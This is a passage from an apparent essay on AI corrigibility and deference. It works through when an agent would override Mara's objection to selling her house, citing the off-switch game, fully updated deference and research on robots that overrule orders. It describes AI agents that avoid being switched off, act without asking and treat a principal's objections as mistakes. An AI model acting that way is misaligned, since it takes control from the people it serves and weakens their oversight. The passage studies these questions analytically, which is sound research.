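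| Agent's confidence before the "no" | Objects if right | Objects if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of error after the "no" | Sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 80% | 2.7 | 12% | No |
| 99% | 30% | 80% | 2.7 | 2.6% | Yes |
| 95% | 97% | 97% | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| 95% | 2% | 60% | 30 | 61% | No |
| 99% | 2% | 60% | 30 | 23% | No |

So as an agent gets better at predicting Mara, most of her objections will give it less information, but a few will give it much more. Those few can give even an agent that is 99% sure enough reason to stop. But the agent has to write down its expectations beforehand, because almost any refusal looks predictable in hindsight.

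### The off-switch game

The calculations so far concern an agent that has already heard the objection. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would want to give a person the chance to object in the first place. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The robot wants U to be high but doesn't know what it is. It moves first, and it can do one of three things:

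- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- propose the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (yielding U) or switches the robot off (yielding 0);
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average. If the robot doesn't wait, it takes the better of acting and stopping, which is worth max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to wait is the difference:

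Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Mara allows 70% of right sales and 20% of wrong ones. For the agent that is 95% sure, letting her decide is worth 0.95 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 5.65, against 4.5 for selling at once, so Δ is +1.15. At 99%, Δ is −2.17 and the agent would rather sell without asking. Δ reaches zero at 80/83 again because the trade-off is the same, in that letting Mara decide loses 10 whenever she blocks a right sale and saves 100 whenever she blocks a wrong one.

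Theorem 1 covers a perfectly rational person, who allows the action if U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. With such a person, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot can infer from her decision whether the action is good for her. This holds however confident the robot is. If Mara blocked every wrong sale and no right ones, even the 99% agent would gain 1 point by waiting.

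Under Corollary 1, waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the person is rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. If an agent is certain that selling is worth +10 to Mara and expects her to block 30% of right sales, it expects to lose 3 points by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an off switch can still be useful even if the robot knows someone's preferences exactly, because she may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't. If Mara has promised the workshop to a joiner in a conversation the agent never heard, the agent could understand her perfectly and still make a sale she knows would be a disaster.

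They also consider someone whose use of the switch is unrelated to U, as if lightning had struck the robot. Waiting is then never better than the better of acting and stopping. This is another case of screening off. If an agent thinks Mara is equally likely to refuse whether the sale is good or bad for her, it gains nothing by waiting to see whether she refuses.

Real people fall between these extremes, and the paper represents them with a *noisily rational* person, for whom π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). Here β measures noise, so a higher β means worse decisions (in the Boltzmann formula given earlier it measured reliability and ran the other way). Such a person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

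Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′(U) is how steeply her willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favours waiting, to the extent that her decisions follow what is good for her. The more the robot expects to gain by following its own guess, the more it loses when she overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

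The noisily rational model makes Mara more reliable than the example does. If β is set so that she blocks 30% of the sales that are right for her, the formula implies that she would allow only about one disastrous sale in 4,800, whereas in the example she allows one in five. Yet this improvement barely changes the agent's behaviour, since it would stop asking her at about 97.1% confidence instead of 96.4%. The agent stops asking mainly because she blocks so many sales that are right for her. If she blocked only 2% of those and 60% of the wrong ones, it would keep asking until it was about 99.7% sure. The agent would therefore give Mara's objections more weight if she objected less readily.

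Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more doubt than its evidence warrants does less good for the person it serves, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. Making an agent doubt itself more in order to make it more deferential can therefore make it less useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, describes the same tension from the person's side. According to its summary of work by Milli and others, an agent that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can do better for her than one that obeys her literally, so blind obedience isn't optimal if the agent's model is good enough. The paper also notes that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or the person is irrational.

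Later versions of the game use more realistic assumptions and keep the central result. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn a person's preferences from examples of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. They prove that when the person is only boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Their sequel, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers a person who has to choose between options she can't compare. She may choose differently on different days, and a robot that makes the usual assumption that she always has a preference will take this for irrationality and grow less willing to defer. Mara, for example, may never have weighed the workshop against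 her job. If she leans one way in March and the other in April, the agent should conclude that she hasn't settled the question, but an agent that makes the usual assumption would conclude that she is a bad judge of it.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

In the original game, the robot learns about the person only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. Mara's agent has such a source in years of her messages. The problem of fully updated deference arises from this possibility, and it is easier to assess one premise at a time.

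1. The agent aims at what Mara truly wants, and it is unsure what that is.
2. It lets her stop it because she knows something about her wishes that it doesn't.
3. Her knowledge affects what she says and does. Otherwise her objections would carry no information, and the agent would have no reason of this kind to heed them.
4. The agent can therefore learn what she knows by observing her, and in time it will learn everything that her behaviour can reveal.
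5. If any doubt remains after that, nothing she does can settle it. The agent weighs the remaining possibilities by their probabilities and acts on the average, just as it would act on a fixed goal.
6. It is better than she is at achieving that goal, so it expects a worse result if it lets her stop it.
7. An agent that foresees all this has a reason to avoid being stopped even before it has finished learning.

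An example with invented scores shows how the premises work together. Suppose Mara wants to sell her house, keep it or rent it out, and the agent thinks these equally likely. If the agent guesses now, it scores 10 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, or 3.3 on average. If it leaves the matter to her, she does what she wants but not very efficiently, for a score of 8, so deferring is better than guessing. But if the agent can watch her for a month, learn which option she wants and then carry it out well, it scores 10. Its uncertainty is a reason not to act yet, but no longer applies once the month is over.

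Designers can't avoid this problem by making the agent believe it will learn nothing from watching Mara, because by premise 3 it would then expect to learn nothing from her objections either.

A published reply holds that this is a weak argument against building uncertainty about goals into AI systems. It grants that the agent will eventually stop deferring, but questions whether that would be bad. If the agent gave some probability to Mara's true wishes at the start and has reasoned correctly from all the evidence since, its conclusion about them should be right, and stopping it would leave her worse off by her own standards. In the standard worked example of the problem, the AI starts by giving the person's true goals zero probability, which no amount of evidence could correct. An agent might also reason badly, but this would threaten almost any design. On this view, fully updated deference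 combines the problem of choosing a starting range of possibilities that includes the truth with the problem of keeping an AI's beliefs accurate when competition rewards developers more for what their systems can do.

The reply is right that the argument gives no reason to leave uncertainty out. An agent without any doubt about Mara's wishes would gain nothing by asking her even in its first month. But people who worry about fully updated deference mostly wanted a person's power to stop an AI as insurance in case its designers got the starting range wrong, and doubt within that range doesn't provide this. (An agent whose range leaves out the truth has a misspecified model, which needs separate treatment.)

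Premise 4 also looks less secure for one person's wishes than for the fixed goals in the argument, because it assumes that there is something complete for the agent to learn. The agent can't observe a decision that Mara hasn't yet made, and she may change her mind when she retires. Some defenders of goal uncertainty think that agents are far enough from learning everything for the uncertainty to be useful in the meantime. That seems plausible for most of what a personal agent does, and least plausible for habits and tastes it has observed many times.

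### Uncertain agents that still don't wait

An agent can have a lot left to learn about what its principal wants and still decline to wait for an answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows this with an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would want it. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers truthfully, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a point more.

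Suppose Alice sometimes answers misleadingly, turning down a hotel she would like or accepting one she would dislike. If she does this more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. People can easily exceed that rate, since they misspeak, answer strategically and deceive themselves about what they want. For any rate of misleading answers above zero, Rob stops deferring once he is confident enough.

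Neth's example also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. When Rob defers, it has to do what she says. If it could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would never expect to lose by listening. With 2% of answers misleading, listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Similarly, the 99% agent is willing to ask Mara what she thinks, but it will sell the house whatever she answers. So an agent's willingness to hear objections is poor evidence that an objection can change its decision.

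Some agents might not want to hear an objection. The theorem that free information never hurts on average, which Neth credits to I. J. Good, applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent designed to give extra weight to the worst case may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly. The theorem also assumes that asking changes only the agent's beliefs, but a proposal from Rob might change what Alice wants.

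Neth agrees that ignoring Alice when she is likely to be mistaken looks sensible if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable, but thinks it looks terrible if they are strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down exactly what people want. If a robot's deference depends on its starting beliefs about people, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

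Private information creates a further reason not to wait, even when the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate it with an AI that writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

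| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. They do better, averaging 1.75 points, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code can do little harm, and the AI knows this but the person doesn't.

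Garber and colleagues also prove a general version of screening off. Call a person's observations *redundant* if they add no information about the situation beyond what the AI's observations already provide. In that case, the two have an optimal way to play in which the AI never waits for her. Likewise, if the AI's observations are redundant given hers, it can always wait without losing anything. At the third stage of the capability gap, Mara's observations are nearly redundant, but only if the agent has somehow learned everything she knows, including what it was like to stand in the kitchen last spring.

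Communication between the person and the AI can either reduce or increase deference. If the person can pass on everything she has observed, the AI never needs to wait for her. If the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her. Partial communication has inconsistent effects. In a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system, giving the person a more exact version number raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33 but makes the AI ask less often. In principle, then, the agent could tell Mara everything it knows and let her decide without lowering the payoff. But she can't absorb ten years of evidence by Friday, and the wider the gap between them, the smaller the share of the agent's knowledge she can take in and use.

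The game doesn't count the burden of interrupting the person. In Mara's case, the 95% agent gains 1.15 points by waiting, so it wouldn't ask if the interruption took away more than that. This burden matters more for small decisions than for a house. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent shouldn't automatically hand over the decisions it is most uncertain about, since the person may be no better placed to make them. Handing over is most useful before an irreversible step, while the person can still choose the other options. The agent should therefore consult Mara before it accepts the offer and ask about whatever would most change its decision, which may not be what it is least sure about.

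In all these results, whether the agent defers depends on what it expects to gain by deferring. Some researchers would rather build deference in directly. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate utilities to the agent's goals, which guarantees deference in an adapted version of the game with private information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about anyone's preferences.

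### When Mara should defer to the agent

Mara's objection is evidence for the agent, but the agent's account is also evidence she should use in her own decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that she would want to sell on reflection. She believes the agent would tell her so in 90% of cases where it was true and 10% of cases where it was false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so hearing the account should raise her estimate to about 69%.

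Mara would now think the agent is probably right about her, but she should still refuse to let it sell. With the scores used above, a sale is worthwhile only if the chance that she would want it is more than 10 in 11, or about 91%. To raise her estimate from 20% to that level, the agent would have to be 40 times as likely to give its account if it were true as if it were false. So her refusal may only mean that she finds a 31% chance of losing her parents' house by mistake too high, not that she has ignored the agent or thinks she knows better.

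Philosophers have asked more generally what it takes to defer to an expert. The obvious principle, known as *Reflection*, is to adopt whatever opinion the expert turns out to have. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object that this is impossible with a modest expert, who isn't certain that her own opinions are the expert's. A common repair is to adopt the opinion she would have if she learned that she was the expert. But this allows deference to someone who is reliably wrong. Dorst and colleagues describe a supposed expert who gives a probability of only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. A person who starts at 50–50 would do better to ignore him, but the repaired principle still counts that person as deferring to him.

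They propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to have any decision made with the expert's opinions rather than one's own, and they compare this to giving someone power of attorney. It turns out to be equivalent to a condition on beliefs that they call *total trust*. For any quantity X and any threshold t, if Mara learns only that the agent's estimate of X is at least t, then her own estimate must also be at least t:

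E(X | agent's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

For example, if she learned that the agent expected her to rate her life after the sale at 7 out of 10 or higher, she would have to expect a rating of at least 7 too. Total trust requires this deference on every question, including how much the workshop should matter to her.

Few experts deserve that, and Mara can trust her agent only on some questions. The online essay *local trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice, who is better than you at predicting rain. If you learn only that she is at least 75% confident of rain, your own estimate should be 75%. If you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, your estimate should be 70%, because you know that she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would rather bet on her opinions than on your original ones, but you would prefer to bet on the opinions you form after hearing hers. Her opinion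 would screen off yours only if you copied her number exactly, as Reflection requires. Mara can therefore accept that the agent predicts her better than she predicts herself and still improve on its forecast, if she knows something about its habits, such as a tendency to treat her as more calculating than she is.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) reaches a similar position without the mathematics. It argues that a person should treat an AI authority's output as a reason to weigh alongside her own, and keep checking that the AI is reliable. This advice works for questions on which Mara has reasons of her own. She has almost none about the price of roofing, so weighing her vague impression against the agent's survey would probably make her estimate worse.

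Total trust assumes that the expert has the same goals as the person deferring to it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and ask when someone should delegate to an agent whose goals may differ from hers. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its goals match hers, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it. For Mara to be willing to delegate every decision, she would have to agree with how the agent ranked any two actions if she learned exactly what it believed and valued. She has no way to find out whether she would agree, and a good record with the tax bills wouldn't show it.

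Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues imagine someone who will have to bet on rain and thinks the chances are even. She can consult an agent that says 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't. The agent is badly underconfident, and for some bets she would disagree with its choice if she knew which figure it had given. She should still let it bet for her, because its errors never leave her worse off than her own guess would. An agent's greater reach can also justify delegation. Mara's agent might find buyers she would never meet, and some might want to keep the house standing. But it can also get her into worse situations than she would have found alone, and an offer that expires on Friday may be one.

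Before letting the agent make the decision about the house, Mara would need to know how reliable it is on questions like this one, and she would need a long track record to find out. In the earlier calculation, an agent that was 95% sure should have stopped when she objected, and one that was 99% sure should have gone ahead. If she checked 20 accounts, an agent that is right 99% of the time would get them all right 82% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would do so 36% of the time. A perfect run of 20 would so favour the better agent by little more than two to one. A hundred correct accounts would settle the matter, but they would mostly concern small things that she could check. Herrmann and colleagues observe that people can learn when to delegate by trial and error, and that this works less well as the stakes rise. Mara could let the agent choose her groceries for a year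 and see how often she minded, but she can't sell her parents' house several times to find out whether the agent was right.

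## Objections as a sign of errors the agent cannot see

The probabilities in Mara's case have so far come from the agent. It was 95% or 99% sure of its account, and it used its own beliefs about when and why she refuses things to calculate how much her "no" should lower that figure. If those beliefs are wrong, the calculation will be wrong too, and nothing in it will show the error. Someone who doubts those beliefs, such as Mara's brother, may therefore learn a good deal from an objection even if the agent learns nothing from it.

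### Doubt within a model and doubt about it

An agent that buys its principal's ice cream might be certain that she loves vanilla, even though she asks for chocolate. The agent thinks vanilla lovers are either candid, and ask for chocolate only 5% of the time, or embarrassed by such a plain taste, and ask for it 90% of the time. It starts out 90% sure that she is candid. By her third request for chocolate, it is 99.8% sure that she is embarrassed. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything she said, but it still brings her vanilla because it started out certain that she loves it.

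The agent was uncertain only about which of its hypotheses was true. It gave zero probability to her liking chocolate, so its model is *misspecified*, and no amount of evidence can lead it to the truth.

Adding the truth to the list may not be enough. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that she loves chocolate, and that if she does, she would ask for it 95% of the time. Three requests for chocolate raise the chance that she loves it to 10.5%, but ten more raise it only to about 17%, because an embarrassed vanilla lover asks for chocolate nearly as often as a chocolate lover. If both asked equally often, further requests wouldn't raise it at all.

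An outsider can ask a question that the agent's calculation leaves out, which is whether the model is any good. Suppose the agent has given Mara twelve accounts of what she would want done about the house, and she has objected to eight. The agent forecast all eight objections and has an explanation for each, so it changes nothing. Her brother starts with a 10% suspicion that the agent is missing something about the house that matters to her. On the figures used earlier, she objects to 30% of right accounts and 80% of wrong ones. She would then object about 33% of the time to an agent that is right 95% of the time, and 55% of the time to one that is wrong about the house half the time. Eight objections in twelve are about 13 times as likely with the worse agent, so the brother's suspicion should rise to about 60%. (This treats the objections as independent, which overstates their weight if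 she is refusing the same thing again and again.)

The agent's forecasts showed that it knew she would object, but not that it knew why.

### Two models of Mara that predict the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot work out what a person wants from her behaviour without also assuming something about how she makes mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her policy, π = p(R), which specifies what she does in every situation. To isolate the problem, they suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her. At the third stage of the capability gap, Mara's agent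 knows her policy almost this well.

Suppose the buyer offers $300,000 for the house, and the agent has worked out that Mara would refuse anything below $400,000. Two models explain this equally well:

| | Her attachment is a mistake | Her attachment is a value |
|---|---|---|
| What the house is really worth to her | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| What mistaken reluctance adds to her price | $150,000 | $0 |
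| Lowest offer she accepts | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Her answer to $300,000 | No | No |
| Would selling at $300,000 serve her values? | Yes | No |

Both models predict the same response from Mara at every price. If she also asks a high price for her father's tools, the first model can explain that by the same mistake and the second by the same value. Suppose the agent starts out 95% sure of the first model. Each refusal is equally likely under both, so after years of messages and a hundred refusals, the agent is still 95% sure. An agent can therefore predict every objection Mara makes and still be wrong to call them errors.

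Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any values are compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn those values into that behaviour. When many theories fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. In one, Mara wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants exactly whatever she does. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which her values are reversed and she pursues the opposite of what she values.

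They conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. One objection comes from physics. A physicist could also divide the history of the world into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, for example with a "law" that simply lists everything that happens, yet physicists have done well by preferring simple theories. The reasonable explanation of Mara might likewise turn out to be the shortest. But a physicist who only wants predictions loses nothing if her laws contain a pointless double negative. Mara's agent has to discard the part of the explanation it regards as her mistakes and act on the rest, so two explanations that predict equally well can lead it to do opposite things.

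People do judge one another's values and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which nobody could have learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An agent trained on human writing has probably picked up many of these assumptions, so it is unlikely to decide that Mara hates everything she does. They help less where sensible people disagree, as they do about whether turning down a good price for a parents' house is a lapse of judgment.

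How someone reaches a decision can reveal what she wants when her behaviour doesn't. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money, or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. The steps that led to her call would show which, but if Alice is human, somebody would have to know what the steps in her brain mean. Mara's stated reasons are an easier guide to how she decided, though the stocking and photograph experiments show that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons.

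### Robots that overrule orders

None of this means that an agent should always do as it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game in which a person orders a robot to take one of several actions and the robot decides whether to comply. As in the game from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they share a reward that depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The reward for an action a is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the action's features, such as its cost or how long it takes, and θ is how much she cares about each. The robot learns about θ from her orders. She usually orders something good for her, but sometimes makes a mistake.

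The robot can do better than its orders because slips tend to cancel out. After fifty orders it may know what she cares about well enough to recognise the fifty-first as a mistake. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following the order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's choice − reward of the order]

A blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero. A robot that acts on its average estimate of θ never has a negative advantage, provided its model is right. Such a robot obeys blindly only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, its advantage approaches the maximum, and eventually it follows only the orders that are best for her. The worse her orders are, the larger its eventual advantage, although it takes longer to learn from them.

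Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Those with extra features were more obedient than robots with the right list, and still reached the full advantage eventually. Suppose Mara's agent keeps track of price, upkeep and travelling time, but has no feature for the workshop. It then treats her orders to protect the workshop as mistakes and overrules them. An agent with extra features has more ways to make sense of an order, and it can learn from later orders that most of the extra features don't matter to her.

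They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, and checks each time whether the values that best fit that order would have led it to choose the action the person ordered. If its list of features is adequate, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is no too often, the robot takes this as a sign that it doesn't understand her, and goes on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

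They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Armstrong and Mindermann point out a danger in the argument. A robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, and if it had wrongly classed her values as mistakes, it would take control to do something she doesn't want.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

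Mara's agent could also check whether it understands each objection. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) observes that even methods that track uncertainty try to find which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In its example, a robot arm's model includes the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from people. Someone pushes the arm away from her body. The push also changes the arm's height, and the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

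To prevent this, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate its *situational confidence*, the β of the Boltzmann formula, which is higher for a more reliable chooser. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it along with the person's goals. The robot assigns a high β to any goal that makes the push look sensible. If no goal does, β is low for all of them, and the push barely changes what the robot believes she wants.

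Doing this in full is too slow while the arm is moving, so the robot takes a shortcut:

1. It works out how the push changed the features it knows about, such as height above the table.
2. It finds the gentlest push that would have made the same change.
3. It compares the two. With u for the actual push and u* for the gentlest one, β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind the effort.
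4. It converts β into a probability that it can explain the correction, using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
5. It changes its estimate of her goals in proportion to a weight w between 0 and 1, which rises with that probability.

The last step is

new θ = old θ − α·w·(features after the push − features as planned)

where α sets how fast the robot learns. Ordinary methods always use w = 1. Someone who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop, the robot should suspect that she meant something else.

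Bobu and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot's model included the feature they were correcting in only two of the four tasks. The new method ended significantly closer to the intended behaviour than the ordinary one when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two performed about equally well when it was included (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot had understood them or done the task as they wanted. The method reduces unintended learning from corrections, but it doesn't add the missing feature to the robot's model.

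Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask when it is working with the person, or dismiss the correction and carry on when it is doing a task near her. Carrying on may be reasonable when the task involves a cup of coffee. But Mara's agent would also be following the second suggestion if it failed to understand her refusal, learned nothing from it and sold the house. An agent that doesn't understand an objection has good reason to learn less from it, but it also has reason to stop before taking a step that nobody can undo.

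The method can also fail to detect an error. In one test, people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from their bodies, which it had no feature for. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which it did have a feature for, so it inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Mara's agent could make the same mistake if the proposals that threaten the workshop, which she tends to refuse, are also the ones she is asked to decide in a hurry. It would conclude that she dislikes being rushed and offer her a later deadline.

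Bobu and colleagues consider this kind of failure perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more likely one of them is to fit any given correction fairly well, so the robot mistakes a gap in its model for slight noise. Only more, and more varied, data can reveal the gap. The method also can't distinguish a fault in the list of things people might want from a fault in the assumptions about how people choose.

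This matters more for an agent built on a language model than for an arm with three features, because the agent can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of a richer model, which still seems right because it leaves fewer things out, but anything it does leave out will be harder to notice. For such an agent, the number of different explanations it has needed might be a better warning than one unexplained refusal. If it has attributed Mara's eight objections to grief, a bad week at work, dislike of the buyer and distrust of machines, it should consider whether something it has left out would explain them all.

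### Errors that greater capability would leave

The robots in these experiments were simple, with fixed lists of features. A far more capable agent would know that its model might be misspecified and would check. It could add new hypotheses whenever its forecasts failed, and so find the gap in its model long before Mara noticed one. This is a good reply for many errors. If the agent didn't know that the workshop mattered, it would be surprised when she turned down a bigger house without one, and it could investigate. Greater capability should also correct false beliefs about roofing and crude assumptions about how people make mistakes.

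But the agent finds these errors because a forecast fails. The two models in the table make the same predictions about what Mara will do, so her behaviour can't show the agent which one is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann say that methods of inferring values from behaviour can't establish a reasonable answer by themselves, "no matter how powerful they become". A more capable agent could work out each model's implications in more detail, but it would still need an assumption from elsewhere to choose between them.

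The rule an agent uses to infer values from behaviour can go wrong in the same way. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that this rule matters far more than the probabilities the agent starts with. Suppose an AI assumes that people know what they want and choose it fairly reliably. If it gives someone heroin and she asks for more, it counts her request as evidence that she wants heroin and doesn't notice the error. A commenter replies that a well-designed assistant wouldn't deliberately rig its evidence like this, but accepts that it could still learn the wrong preferences and act on them.

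Greater capability might even make these errors harder to find, because the agent would get better at explaining objections away. It would also have little direct evidence about decisions Mara makes only once. It could study other people who sold their parents' houses, but it would be assuming she is like them.

An objection doesn't prove that the agent has confused values with mistakes. A man who demands his car keys after six drinks is making a mistake, and he would probably have said so before the first drink. People are also unreliable judges of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their values can change with the order of the questions, so the agent can't settle the matter by asking Mara once.

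Still, if she says "It isn't grief. I want the workshop to stay in the family", she is disputing the agent's assumption that her attachment is a mistake, which its data never supported. The agent may have forecast this objection, but that is no reason to dismiss it, since she would be expected to say it whether her attachment is a mistake or something she values. The agent could more accurately tell her that she would want to sell the house in the first case and keep it in the second, and that nothing it has observed shows which is true.

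## Reasons to honour an objection that carries no information

Suppose the agent has made no mistake. Mara would want to sell the house after any sensible kind of reflection, and the agent knows this. It also foresaw her refusal, so hearing her "no" gives it no new information. In the off-switch game, such an agent would expect a worse outcome from deferring to her than from acting. If it should still leave the house unsold, the reason must be something other than the information it gets from her objection.

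Perhaps nobody will ever be justified in assuming that a real agent is right about what its principal would want. But a reason to honour an objection even when the agent is right also applies when the agent is merely confident.

### Making up one's mind

Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who is asked whether she believes it will rain answers by looking at the sky rather than by examining her own mind. Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) builds an account of self-knowledge on this observation about beliefs and extends it to many wants and intentions.

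1. When Mara asks herself whether she wants to keep the house, she normally answers by thinking about the house, meaning the workshop, the roof and the money.
2. In reaching an answer, she makes up her mind. She isn't discovering a want that was already there, as she might discover that she has a temperature.
3. Someone with better evidence can correct a discovery, but nobody else can make up her mind for her.
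4. The agent can therefore know in advance what she will say without having done what she does by saying it.

Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her. When she asks herself whether the parent did abandon her, she may still answer no. She knows about her anger as her analyst does, as a fact about a person who happens to be her. If the agent persuaded Mara, she could end up in the same position, believing that she would want to sell but finding no reason to sell when she thought about the house itself.

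Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that people's attitudes often don't follow their reasons, and that people infer much of what they know about themselves, as an observer would. A man can be sure that a spider is harmless and still be afraid of it. Moran accepts that some desires, such as hunger, don't respond to deliberation. If Mara's attachment is like hunger, "I want to keep it" is a report after all, and the agent's report may be more accurate than hers. Her case is probably mixed, because she can't decide to stop missing her father but can decide what to do about his workshop.

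Even if Cassam is wrong, the argument has a more serious limit. It concerns what Mara decides this week, whereas the agent's account is about what she would want after reflecting, which she hasn't done. When she says "I'm keeping it", she makes up her mind, but the agent could still be right that she would change it on reflection.

### Forecasts that depend on whether she believes them

In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman argues that people who are deciding what to do may ignore the evidence about what they will do. Normally, a person should predict only what her evidence supports. But if Mara decides whether to keep her house by saying "I'm going to keep it", she may say so whatever the evidence suggested, because saying it will make it true. She could equally have said "I'm going to sell". Velleman thinks people mistake this licence for freedom from prior causes. The AI agent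 may have known all along which one she would say, and she is free only in that she doesn't have to consult its prediction first.

The physicist Donald MacKay had gone further in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960). He imagines a scientist who has a complete description of a man's brain and uses it to predict his choice. The man's beliefs are states of his brain, so if he came to believe the prediction, his brain would no longer match the description. The scientist could allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if the man believed it, but it would rest on a false description if he didn't. MacKay concludes that the man is not unconditionally bound to accept any prediction before he chooses, though onlookers may be right to accept one all along.

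How far this helps Mara depends on what believing a forecast would do to her:

| Mara's temperament | If she believes she will sell | If she believes she will keep it | Forecast that is true once she believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | She keeps it | She sells | Neither |
| Suggestible | She sells | She keeps it | Either |
| Steady | She keeps it | She keeps it | "You will keep it" |

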